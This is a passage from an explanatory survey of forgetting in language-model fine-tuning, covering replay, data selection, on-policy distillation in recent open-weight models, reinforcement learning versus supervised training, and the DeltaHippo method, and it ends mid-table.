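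### Predicting what a model will forget

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) asked whether a developer could use earlier training runs to predict what a model will forget. They fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-7B on 85 different tasks, one task per copy, and measured how much the loss rose on each of about 142,000 pieces of its pretraining text. The results form a matrix with a row for each task and a column for each piece of text.

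Such a matrix has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. This invented example shows how that allows prediction:

| New task | Chemistry page | News story | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Tax law | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Welsh | ? | 0.08 | ? |

Training on tax law raises the loss on every example three times as much as training on poetry does. If poetry's number is 1, then tax law's is 3, and the numbers for the chemistry page, the news story and the Python script are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10. For Welsh, the developer measures only the news story, whose loss rises by 0.08. The number for Welsh is therefore 0.08 / 0.04 = 2, so the loss should rise by 0.04 on the chemistry page and 0.20 on the Python script.

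Jin and Ren then sample old examples in proportion to e^(predicted rise / 0.1). In the Welsh example, that gives the chemistry page a 13% chance of replay, the news story 20% and the Python script 67%.

In a rank-one matrix, the Python script is forgotten most whatever the new task is, so a developer could use the same replay list every time. Real forgetting partly follows this pattern. A rank-one matrix explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo experiments, and a sum of three such matrices explained at least 69%. The extra matrices capture effects that depend on the task. For example, OLMo-7B forgot pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when it learned to summarise, and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three matrices explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in the newer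 OLMo 2. Forgetting may therefore get harder to predict as models improve.

For each new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 old examples and used the pattern to estimate the damage to the rest. They also predicted which answers an instruction-tuned OLMo would start getting wrong. Their best method scored 58 on a 0-to-100 scale that balances false alarms against misses, compared with 6 for random guessing.

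The content of the examples predicted forgetting much less well. Neither shared vocabulary nor the dot product of gradients had a correlation above 0.1 with forgetting in OLMo-1B. The dot product result seems to conflict with the evidence that dot products separate the answers a model forgets from those it keeps. One possible reason is that Jin and Ren computed the old examples' gradients before 1,000 steps of training, and an estimate meant for a small step may not hold over so many steps.

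Replaying the examples with the largest predicted losses reduced forgetting on other old text significantly more than random replay did in most tests. The usual method requires fine-tuning twice, once to measure forgetting and once with the chosen replay examples. A version that uses less compute replays random examples for the first tenth of training, then switches to chosen ones. It beat random replay in three of the tests. A variant of MIR did not beat random replay, probably because it considered too few candidates.

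The lower loss barely improved benchmark scores. The instruction-tuned OLMo declined most at following instructions, where its average score fell from 39.9% to 21.0% after fine-tuning on four other tasks without replay. The score was also 21.0% with random replay, and 21.1% when predicted losses were used to choose the replayed examples. On difficult reasoning tasks, the three scores were 36.8%, 36.9% and 36.9%, down from 37.7% before fine-tuning. Replayed examples made up only about 3% of the training examples, so a larger share might have helped more.

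### Choosing the new data instead

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing the new data. Kim and colleagues studied this in preference training. They scored each pair of answers in three ways:

- The margin is the model's average log-probability per token for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one, before training.
- The length difference is the number of tokens in the preferred answer minus the number in the rejected one.
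- The similarity score measures how much vocabulary the prompt and preferred answer share with a sample of general test data.

A margin far from zero is risky in either direction. If the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, further training changes its weights but teaches it little. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, the model has to change a lot to reverse that preference. Length matters because the training method, DPO, adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so a big difference in length can outweigh the difference in quality.

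To test each score, Kim and colleagues used it to divide the pairs into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each. Training on the group with the safest margins lowered the average of five general benchmarks by 0.1 points, while training on the group with the riskiest margins lowered it by 3.5. For length, the losses were 0.4 and 2.2 points. The groups were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain these differences. Similarity to the general data did not predict forgetting, much as Jin and Ren found for shared vocabulary, but it did predict how much the model learned. Training on the most similar group improved the model's agreement with human preferences less than half as much as training on the least similar group.

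Kim and colleagues then combined the scores and kept the best 5% of the pairs. When they trained Llama to be helpful, it lost 5.4 points with all the pairs, 2.1 with a random 5%, and 0.9 with the selected 5%. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 7B and with training for harmlessness. In all four cases, using less data accounted for more than half of the reduction in forgetting. Selection made a bigger difference to learning than to forgetting. The selected 5% improved agreement with human preferences slightly more than the full dataset did, whereas a random 5% improved it less.

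The results also varied by skill, which the averages don't show. In three of the four cases, models trained on the selected pairs followed instructions slightly less well than those trained on random pairs, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. They did better in mathematics in all four cases, and better or equally well in coding. A developer using a different set of benchmarks might therefore have judged the selection less favourably.

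### Can choosing one skill harm another?

In the earlier example with two parameters, replaying skill A made skill B decline faster than with no replay. None of these experiments shows this effect in a language model, and one gives some evidence against it. Lu and colleagues trained their three-task models on general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems, then also tested them on MMLU, a set of academic questions that was not among the training tasks. Compared with no replay, plain replay raised MMLU scores by 0.3 to 0.9 points, and the full method raised them by 1.1 to 1.7 points.

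The choice of examples can still shift which subjects benefit from replay. Hazard and colleagues trained a model on scientific and philosophical text from five fields, one field at a time. The table shows the model's perplexity at the end of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Replay | Biology | Chemistry | Physical science | Mathematics | Philosophy |
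|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| Random | 12.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Most surprising | 13.8 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 13.6 | 13.4 |

The two kinds of replay had the same average, 15.7, but selecting examples by surprise was worse for biology and physical science and better for the other three fields. Biology and physical science still did far better than with no replay, so selecting by surprise protected them less but did not harm them. Philosophy did best with no replay, probably because the model learned it last and replay took training away from it. This was a small exploratory test. Every field had some stored examples, so the test can't show what happens to a field that gets no replay.

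Bai and colleagues found that performance was more even across bins with their method than with random replay, but they warn that it might neglect minority groups of examples without visibly lowering the overall score. Their algorithm, as written, can also miss later damage in a rare bin. If none of the first few examples from the bin shows damage, the algorithm estimates the bin's damage rate as zero and never samples it again. A developer could fix this by guaranteeing every bin a minimum share of replay, though some replay would then go to skills that don't need it.

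A direct test of whether selective replay harms a skill it leaves out would train three copies of the same model on the same new data: one with no replay, one with random replay, and one with an equal amount of replay that excludes the skill. If the last copy were worse at the skill than the copy with random replay, but no worse than the copy with no replay, selective replay would only have protected the skill less. The test would show that replaying other material had damaged the skill only if the last copy were worse at it than the copy with no replay.

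## What do developers replay when they build a model?

To reduce InstructGPT's alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues replayed ordinary pretraining text by adding a third term to the reinforcement-learning objective:

objective = reward − β × KL penalty + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term is next-token replay of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues drew this text from the general collection rather than selecting material that exercised the damaged skills. They also tried raising β instead of replaying text, but this lowered reward a lot and never fully restored reading comprehension.

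Recent pipelines have several stages of reinforcement learning, and developers now often replay old prompts instead of old documents. The model generates new answers to these prompts, and another version of the model scores every token of each answer.

### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained it by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for work as an agent, and then for general qualities such as factual accuracy and a natural style. They left the KL penalty out of the reasoning stage to speed up learning. A model trained for one goal after another can gradually lose what it learned in earlier stages, so they added a final stage to recover what was lost.

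The teachers in this stage are checkpoints, copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages. Each teacher's prompts come from its own reinforcement-learning data. The current model, called the student, writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. Training then uses the difference:

score of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

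Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 20%. If the teacher gives it 60%, the score is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. If both give it the same probability, the score is zero and nothing changes.

This method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes the text during training, so the teacher corrects the mistakes that the student currently makes. In the self-generated replay described earlier, a frozen copy writes the text before training begins. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) credits data that the model writes during training with reducing forgetting. On-policy distillation is also fast, because every token gets its own score. GLM-5 needed to write only one answer to each prompt in the distillation stage, compared with 32 in the reasoning stage, where the developers had to compare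 the answers' rewards.

NVIDIA uses the same method in the middle of training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights that went through seven further stages after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems often shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics, and training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. The team therefore used distillation after the first two stages to rebalance the model's abilities.

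They picked teachers by taking the checkpoint with the best validation score in each category of benchmark. The main experiments used three:

- The mathematics teacher was the model as it stood before any reinforcement learning.
- The preference teacher was a copy of that same model after RLHF.
- The third teacher came from the checkpoints that followed training in instruction following, science questions and tool use.

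In about 50 steps, distillation raised the score on a benchmark of hard user requests from 71.5 to 85.5, while RLHF from the same starting point reached only 80.7 after 160 steps. In a separate run on mathematics alone, the model recovered its teacher's level on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, within 30 steps. These results cover only skills that had a teacher, so they don't show what happened to skills without one.

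Four more stages of reinforcement learning come after the distillation, so it can't repair any damage they do. Yang and colleagues rely partly on the order of the stages to repair that damage. They train instruction following first because it can lower human-preference scores, and the later RLHF restores those scores with almost no harm to instruction following.

No teacher specialised in translation, and the finished model may have lost some of its ability to translate. It scored 84.1 on translation out of English, compared with 86.2 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same base model. But the two models also had different fine-tuning data, so the gap may not be due to forgetting at all.

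### Specialists as teachers

The Chinese company DeepSeek gives distillation a larger role. For its previous model, it had mixed several subjects in one stage of reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its researchers describe replacing that stage. They first trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or programming, and then trained one student on its own answers to match more than ten of them:

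loss = w₁ × KL(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(student, specialist 2) + …

The weights w usually reflect how important the developers consider each specialist. The developers say this avoids the performance loss that often follows from mixing the subjects in reinforcement learning or averaging the specialists' parameters.

The GLM-5 and Nemotron teams score only the token that the student wrote, which takes less computation. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of about 128,000, because it found that the single-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier "tea" and "coffee" example. Storing that many probabilities for every position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

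DeepSeek trains separate specialists, so each skill has its own copy of the weights until the end. This protects recently learned skills from one another, whereas InstructGPT's method was meant to protect what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Hand-picked and original data

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, stayed closer to InstructGPT's method with Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion weights. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers selected high-quality examples by hand and added a loss on them during reinforcement learning to keep the model from forgetting valuable data or overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. They credit the extra loss with substantially better performance across a wider range of subjects. Measuring how much the hand-picking contributed would require a comparison with a random sample of the same size.

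It is unclear whether Kimi K2's successors keep this loss. The reinforcement learning formula in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) doesn't include it, but neither did K2's main formula. K2's developers described the loss separately, as an addition. K2.5 did inherit from older models through its fine-tuning data, where K2 and its reasoning version wrote some of the answers. For the next model, according to the research notes *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine experts by reinforcement learning and combined them through distillation with several teachers. That stage might have made the extra loss unnecessary, but this is a guess.

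Drayson replayed both stored and model-generated examples when adapting Nemotron 3 Super into Jupiter-N. About 15,000 of the 25,000 replay examples came from NVIDIA's post-training data for the original model. The original model wrote the rest, about 8,200 answers to conversational prompts and instructions and 2,100 longer pieces of reasoning. Drayson chose the replay share by running trials on a model with 4 billion parameters before training the full model, which has 120 billion.

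The adapted model kept the abilities that Drayson measured. Its accuracy on school mathematics went from 93.6% to 94.0%. On a test of following precise instructions, it stayed at 90.2% with reasoning on and rose from 79.9% to 81.0% with reasoning off. With reasoning off, the share of harmful tasks it completed as an agent fell from 78.6% to 73.4%. Its accuracy on academic questions in Welsh rose from 56% to 61%.

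Replay may not be the only reason the model kept its earlier capabilities. Drayson trained only a small set of added weights, at a low learning rate, which could have limited the damage even without replay. The tests also resemble the replayed material. Nemotron 3 Super officially supports seven languages, including French and Japanese, but the benchmarks cover only English and Welsh, so they would not have detected a loss in the other supported languages.

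### Where developers make the choice

| Model | Source of the old behaviour | Material | How developers set the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Pretraining text | The same text | One weight for all of it |
| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from earlier stages | Prompts from the teachers' training sets | "In appropriate proportions" |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Best checkpoint in each benchmark category | Prompts from earlier training sets and a mathematics collection | Three teachers with matching prompts |
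| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | The student's own answers | Weights based on importance |
| Kimi K2 | High-quality examples | The same examples | Selection by hand |
| Jupiter-N | Original data and the original model's answers | Conversation, instructions and reasoning | Trials on a smaller model |

The list of domains matters first, because a skill outside it has no teacher and survives only if the rest of the training happens to preserve it. The prompts determine which part of a teacher's behaviour the student copies. If a mathematics teacher is given only mathematics problems, its knowledge of history has little effect on the student. Proportions and weights determine how far one skill may decline to benefit another.

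Choosing a teacher by its benchmark score can also pass unwanted behaviors to the student. The checkpoint with the highest mathematics score may have developed some that the benchmark doesn't measure, and distillation trains the student to match everything the teacher does on the distillation prompts.

A skill can easily end up with a small share of the training mixture, as refusal does in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2. The model's fine-tuning data contains about 4,000 examples of handling unsafe requests and over 10 million of general conversation. None of the three teachers specialises in refusing, although the preference teacher may have learned some of it. A few thousand examples may be enough to preserve the skill, but a developer would have to test refusal separately, because a model could get worse at it and still score well in mathematics and conversation.

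These accounts come mainly from companies that publish their models' weights. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as industrial examples of on-policy distillation. None of these model families belongs to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The list isn't exhaustive and covers only one method, so it doesn't show whether those three companies replay old material or what they choose. Their mixtures could be quite different from those in the table.

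### Good scores on trained material, losses elsewhere

Distillation can restore a skill when developers have a teacher for it, but they also need to know how it affects other skills. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They made three specialist teachers by training copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on a different mathematics dataset. Fresh copies of the original model then learned from one, two or all three teachers. In other runs, the teacher was Qwen3-32B, a larger model that already outperformed the student on most tests.

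The students reached 96 to 103% of their teachers' scores on the two easier benchmarks, which the researchers treat as in-distribution. On three sets of harder competition problems, which they treat as out-of-distribution, the students scored 2 to 16% below the model they had started from. The table gives the average losses on the harder problems.

| Training | Points below the original model |
|---|---|
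| Reinforcement learning on one dataset (the specialists) | 11.4 |
| Distillation from one specialist | 8.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on mixed datasets | 15.7 |
| Distillation from two or three specialists | 11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 3.0 |

Distillation did less damage than the reinforcement learning it was meant to consolidate, but it didn't restore the original ability. The student also got worse when it learned from Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student at the harder problems, so bad teachers can't be the whole explanation. The prompts were probably too narrow to draw out what that teacher could do.

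The way Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks weakens the result somewhat. They called a benchmark in-distribution if every specialist kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so each out-of-distribution benchmark is one on which at least one specialist got worse. The finding that specialists lost ground on those benchmarks is therefore partly circular. This matters less for the students of Qwen3-32B, because the researchers didn't use them to sort the benchmarks.

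A smaller experiment avoids the problem. The researchers pretrained a model with 100 million weights on invented problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps to produce a teacher. A student distilled from that teacher gained 93 to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of the same length. On problems with 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had trained on, the student gained only 76 to 86% of the teacher's improvement. The student had lost nothing, but it had learned less of the general skill than its scores on 11- to 14-step problems suggested.

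### Tasks that combine two skills

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a student model that learns two skills separately can use them together. The teachers in these runs were larger models that did not come from the student's own training.

- Lessons in coding and tool use raised the share of real software problems that the student could fix from 6.6% to 8.1%. The teacher fixed 9.8%.
- Lessons in mathematics and long documents raised the score on one test of calculation from long documents from 55.4 to 60.6, but lowered another from 50.9 to 49.8.
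- Lessons in coding and long documents improved both skills, yet the score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44. The two teachers scored 50 and 58.

Across the three pairings, the students scored 18 to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. Only one of the four scores fell below the original model's, so most of this gap comes from a failure to improve rather than from forgetting. The teachers' size may explain some of the gap, but the students came within about 4% of the teachers on the separate skills.

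Reinforcement learning on several skills at once can combine them better than distillation does. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers trained a three-layer network on two new operations, each presented separately, and tested it on using them in sequence. Reinforcement learning on both operations at once reached 93% and 90% accuracy in the two possible orders, compared with 78% and 74% for distillation from two teachers.

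### Broader prompts and replay of the original model

Two changes reduced the losses on hard mathematics. First, the researchers kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher but replaced a tenth of the school-level problems with ones from OpenR1, a broader mathematics collection. The student then beat the original model on all five benchmarks. It solved every problem on one competition benchmark, where its teacher solved 95%.

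This result supports choosing broad material, with two reservations. The added problems may have made the training data more similar to the harder tests, in which case those tests no longer measure performance outside the training data. The researchers also counted an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, whereas in the main experiments they averaged over the attempts, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with the losses in the table.

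The second change made the original model one of the teachers. The student still learned school mathematics from a specialist, but the researchers mixed in coding prompts on which it was trained to match the original Qwen3-8B. Compared with plain distillation, this improved five of eight scores outside the trained material and lowered the school mathematics score by only 0.18 points. On the 2025 AIME, the student averaged 67.5%, up from 60.8% without replay and slightly above the original model's 65.8%. With eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, the lead over the original model is four correct answers out of 240.

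Replaying code thus seems to have protected hard mathematics, even though neither the replay nor the specialist's lessons contained any. Replaying one skill apparently helped another here, whereas it did harm in the earlier two-parameter example. To fit this result, the strong form of the thesis would have to count coding as rehearsal for competition mathematics. The result is less informative about the weak form. The researchers also tried replaying instruction-following prompts but give detailed scores only for coding, so the experiment doesn't show whether other material would have worked as well.

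The large pipelines use far more varied prompts than these experiments did, so their models could lose less ability. But a preliminary run with a model of 235 billion weights showed no sign that the problem shrinks with size, so larger models may have it too. In the recipes for GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4, the teachers have already had some post-training. If an ability had declined before the developers saved those teachers, the student would have no better version of it to copy.

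## Can an ability survive without being rehearsed?

The strong thesis fails if a model keeps an old ability through heavy training without rehearsing it. The surveys of published models couldn't settle this, because nobody controlled the training data and some of the training was short. A better test trains two copies of a model on the same prompts, by different methods and without replay. If one copy loses an old ability and the other keeps it, there was clearly enough training to cause forgetting.

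### Reinforcement learning without replay

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. They taught it mathematics, chemistry or tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They used no replay or KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and scores on six general tests. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the general scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing much of the model's old ability.

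*Retaining by Doing* reports a similar comparison with larger models. The new task was instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, and the others from their own attempts. The table shows changes in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

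| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

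These reinforcement learning runs included a light KL penalty. Removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

Some of the abilities that seem lost after supervised training are probably still in the model but no longer used. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%. Training on ten thousand number puzzles is unlikely to have erased the ability to hold a conversation, and more likely led the model to respond to every request as if it were a puzzle.

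### Predicting forgetting from the new task

To find out why the methods differ, Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a three-layer network to label pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as a 0 or an 8. This gave the task many equally good solutions, as most language tasks have.

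The KL divergence between the network's old and new predictions on the digits was the best predictor of how much it forgot about clothing. A curve fitted to the divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, under both training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. In the Qwen experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

A developer can measure this divergence without listing the model's old skills, but the divergence alone can't determine how much the model forgets. A network could change how it labels clothing, the old skill, while its predictions on digits, the new task, stayed the same. Replaying clothing pictures would protect the old skill even if the digit predictions changed as much as they would without replay. The divergence predicts how much training on the new task damages old skills when nothing else protects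 them.

Divergence also predicts forgetting less well in other experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. When a small Llama model trained on MMLU by copying its own earlier answers, the divergence was 39.3 and its scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. Copying the 70B model's answers produced a larger divergence, 48.4, but a smaller drop of 28.9 points.

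The best evidence that the divergence matters comes from experiments that changed it directly. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Supervised training therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and how much it causes depends on which correct answers it teaches.

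An example shows why reinforcement learning tends to find nearby answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 50% of its attempts and with a diagram in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 40%. Keeping only the correct attempts gives a mixture of 83% algebra and 17% diagrams. For any behaviour that is always correct,

KL(new, old) = KL(new, filtered old) + log(1 / share of old attempts that were correct)

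The first term is zero only for the filtered mixture, so that mixture is the perfect solution closest to the original model. Its divergence from the original is log(1/0.6), or 0.51. A model trained to match demonstrations that all use the diagram would have a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30, although its answers would be equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution, under assumptions that real neural networks don't generally meet.

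### Two directions of KL divergence

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Let p be the distribution that a model should match and q the model's own:

forward KL = average of log(p/q) over samples from p

reverse KL = average of log(q/p) over samples from q

Suppose p has two equal peaks, each a different kind of answer with half the probability, while q gives 99% to the first kind and 1% to the second. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. As q's probability for the second kind shrinks towards zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds 0.69. Forward KL heavily penalises q for missing one of p's peaks, whereas reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving answers that p would rarely give.

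Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from an ideal model, which is the original model with its probabilities shifted towards rewarded answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting, because reverse KL penalises a model only lightly for losing one of the peaks in the ideal model's distribution.

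*Retaining by Doing* examines the puzzle with a simulation on a number line. The ideal distribution has a large peak at −3 for old knowledge and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. A model with only one peak has to move it from the old position towards the new one. By the time it had learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the usual reasoning predicts.

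The order reversed when the model started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and one at 0.5. Forward KL trained only on samples from the new peak, so the model moved probability away from its old peak to cover them and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL moved the model's second peak toward the new one and left the old peak largely intact. The two-peak version is arguably more realistic, because a language model can do many separate things. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the researchers moved the new task further from the model's second peak. Reinforcement learning may therefore protect old abilities mainly when the model can already come close to doing the new task.

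### Is a model's own text a kind of rehearsal?

A defender of the strong thesis can argue that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because the model rehearses them in its own text. If so, supervised training on the model's own text should protect them too. *Retaining by Doing* tested this by having each model answer the new task's prompts before training, then fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. After training on MMLU this way, the small Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after reinforcement learning.

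Having Qwen models write new answers at the start of every pass through the data reduced forgetting from supervised training to little or none, and accuracy still matched that of copying the 70B model. Shenfeld and colleagues separately tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also trains on wrong answers. A version that used only the model's correct answers protected old abilities about as well, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

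Fresh text also works differently from replay. If a model trains on samples from its current distribution q and gives them all equal weight, the average gradient is zero:

sum of q × gradient of log q = sum of gradients of q = gradient of 1 = 0

The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, training a model on its own current text doesn't change it, and only differences in reward do. Replay from a frozen copy does pull the model back once it has drifted. On-policy data can limit the loss of an ability, but it can't restore one that has faded, because new samples reflect the faded version.

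Working through mathematics problems also exercises reading, English and arithmetic. But Countdown prompts contain nothing about history or harmful requests, and reinforcement learning on them left the average score on the other tests unchanged.

### A controlled comparison that disagrees

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in several ways, including the loss, the amount of feedback per answer and the source of the training text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these factors by using distillation throughout. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical, scientific and Countdown problems, then trained 1-billion-parameter students to match each teacher's probabilities. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text, whether the loss was forward or reverse KL, and whether the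 learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005. They measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

Whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text made little difference to forgetting. At the lower learning rate, the average on the other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, while at the higher rate it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With forward KL, students reached 71 to 73% on the new tasks at either rate and with either kind of text, so the lower rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing what they learned. In a finer comparison of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in nearly every case.

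Piskorz and colleagues tested several other explanations. They removed the limit on gradient size, replaced full probabilities with single sampled tokens, and trained Qwen students on mathematics problems with answers about five times as long. The learning rate remained the main influence on forgetting in each test. Varying the proportions of student and teacher probabilities used to generate text changed forgetting only modestly.

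Training on the student's own text did have two benefits. Students trained this way scored 10 to 15% higher on a harder version of Countdown, though this lead did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning. Training this way could also preserve an old habit. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, most students switched to Spanish almost completely, but those trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. This is probably because the teacher, given an English opening, still gave a reasonable probability to an English continuation, and reverse KL did not require the student to cover the Spanish alternative.

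The three studies differ in ways that matter:

| | Shenfeld and colleagues | *Retaining by Doing* | Piskorz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reinforcement learning or copying | Reinforcement learning or copying | Distillation on either model's text |
| Other author | Mainly DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | A specialist from the student's family |
| Language model size | 3 billion weights | 1 to 8 billion | 1 to 1.5 billion |
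| Main learning rates | 0.00001 to 0.00009 | 0.000005 or 0.0001 | 0.00001 or 0.00005 |

High learning rates explain part of the disagreement. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen language model on demonstrations, the lowest rate they tried was 0.00001, ten times the rate at which Lin and colleagues found mild forgetting in models of similar size. The small models in *Retaining by Doing* were trained at 0.0001. At 0.00001, supervised training caused less forgetting, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data.

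The learning rate can't explain everything, though. The 8-billion-weight Llama lost 38.5 points at a rate of 0.000005, half the rate at which the distilled students lost almost nothing. The same rate can affect models of different sizes differently, but the kind of target probably matters too. In distillation, the student is trained to match the same teacher wherever the text comes from, so both versions move toward roughly the same predictions. Reinforcement learning has no fixed target, so the model can settle on the correct behaviour closest to its own. If forgetting depends on the model's final predictions, on-policy text should help when it changes those predictions and do little when a teacher fixes them.

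This explanation would reconcile most of the results, including the supervised runs that matched reinforcement learning by imitating a model trained with it. It doesn't obviously explain why a student trained at a higher learning rate loses 11 points or more when it learns the new task equally well. Perhaps students trained at the higher rate moved further from their original predictions to reach the same accuracy. Measuring the KL divergence from the original student at both learning rates would show whether they did.

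### Restricting updates instead of replaying data

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes DeltaHippo, a method that protects old abilities without rehearsing them or relying on the model's own text. It records which internal directions the old inputs used and restricts later changes along them. The name comes from the theory that the hippocampus stores an index of where memories lie in the cortex.

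Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights. If an update changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW × x, so an update perpendicular to all the old inputs doesn't change the old outputs. Suppose the old inputs point along (1, 0) and ordinary training would change one row of weights by (0.3, 0.2). Removing the first component leaves (0, 0.2), which doesn't affect the output for old inputs but still changes the output for a new input such as (0.6, 0.8) by 0.16.

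At the end of each task, DeltaHippo runs that task's data through the model once more without training on it. It finds the directions that carried the most energy, meaning the largest average squared inputs. In later tasks, it multiplies movement in each of these directions by a factor:

factor = f / (f + μ × λ)

Here λ is the energy of old inputs in that direction, f is an estimate of the noise, and μ is the amount of earlier data relative to the latest task. With f = 1, μ = 2 and λ = 50, the weights move only about 1% as far in that direction as they otherwise would. The compressed record omits some directions that old inputs used, so DeltaHippo restricts all unrecorded directions equally, but more weakly. It restricts the gradient and then the step that Adam takes, because Adam rescales each weight's update separately and can turn the restricted gradient back towards protected directions.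 Each training step takes 25 to 33% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning, and the finished model runs without the record.

Kim and Choi tested the method on TACRED, where a model reads a sentence and names the relation between two people, places or organisations. They divided its 40 relations into eight tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B answered 97.5% of the first task's questions correctly after learning that task, and none after learning one more. After the last task, it averaged 37.6% across all eight, compared with 77.4% for DeltaHippo. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B. Its last two columns cover eight relations that the model learned before a very similar one. For example, it learned to identify the city where a person lives before the city where a person died.

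| Method | Final accuracy | Earlier relations answered correctly | Earlier relations mistaken for the later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.1% | 36.6% | 30.8% |
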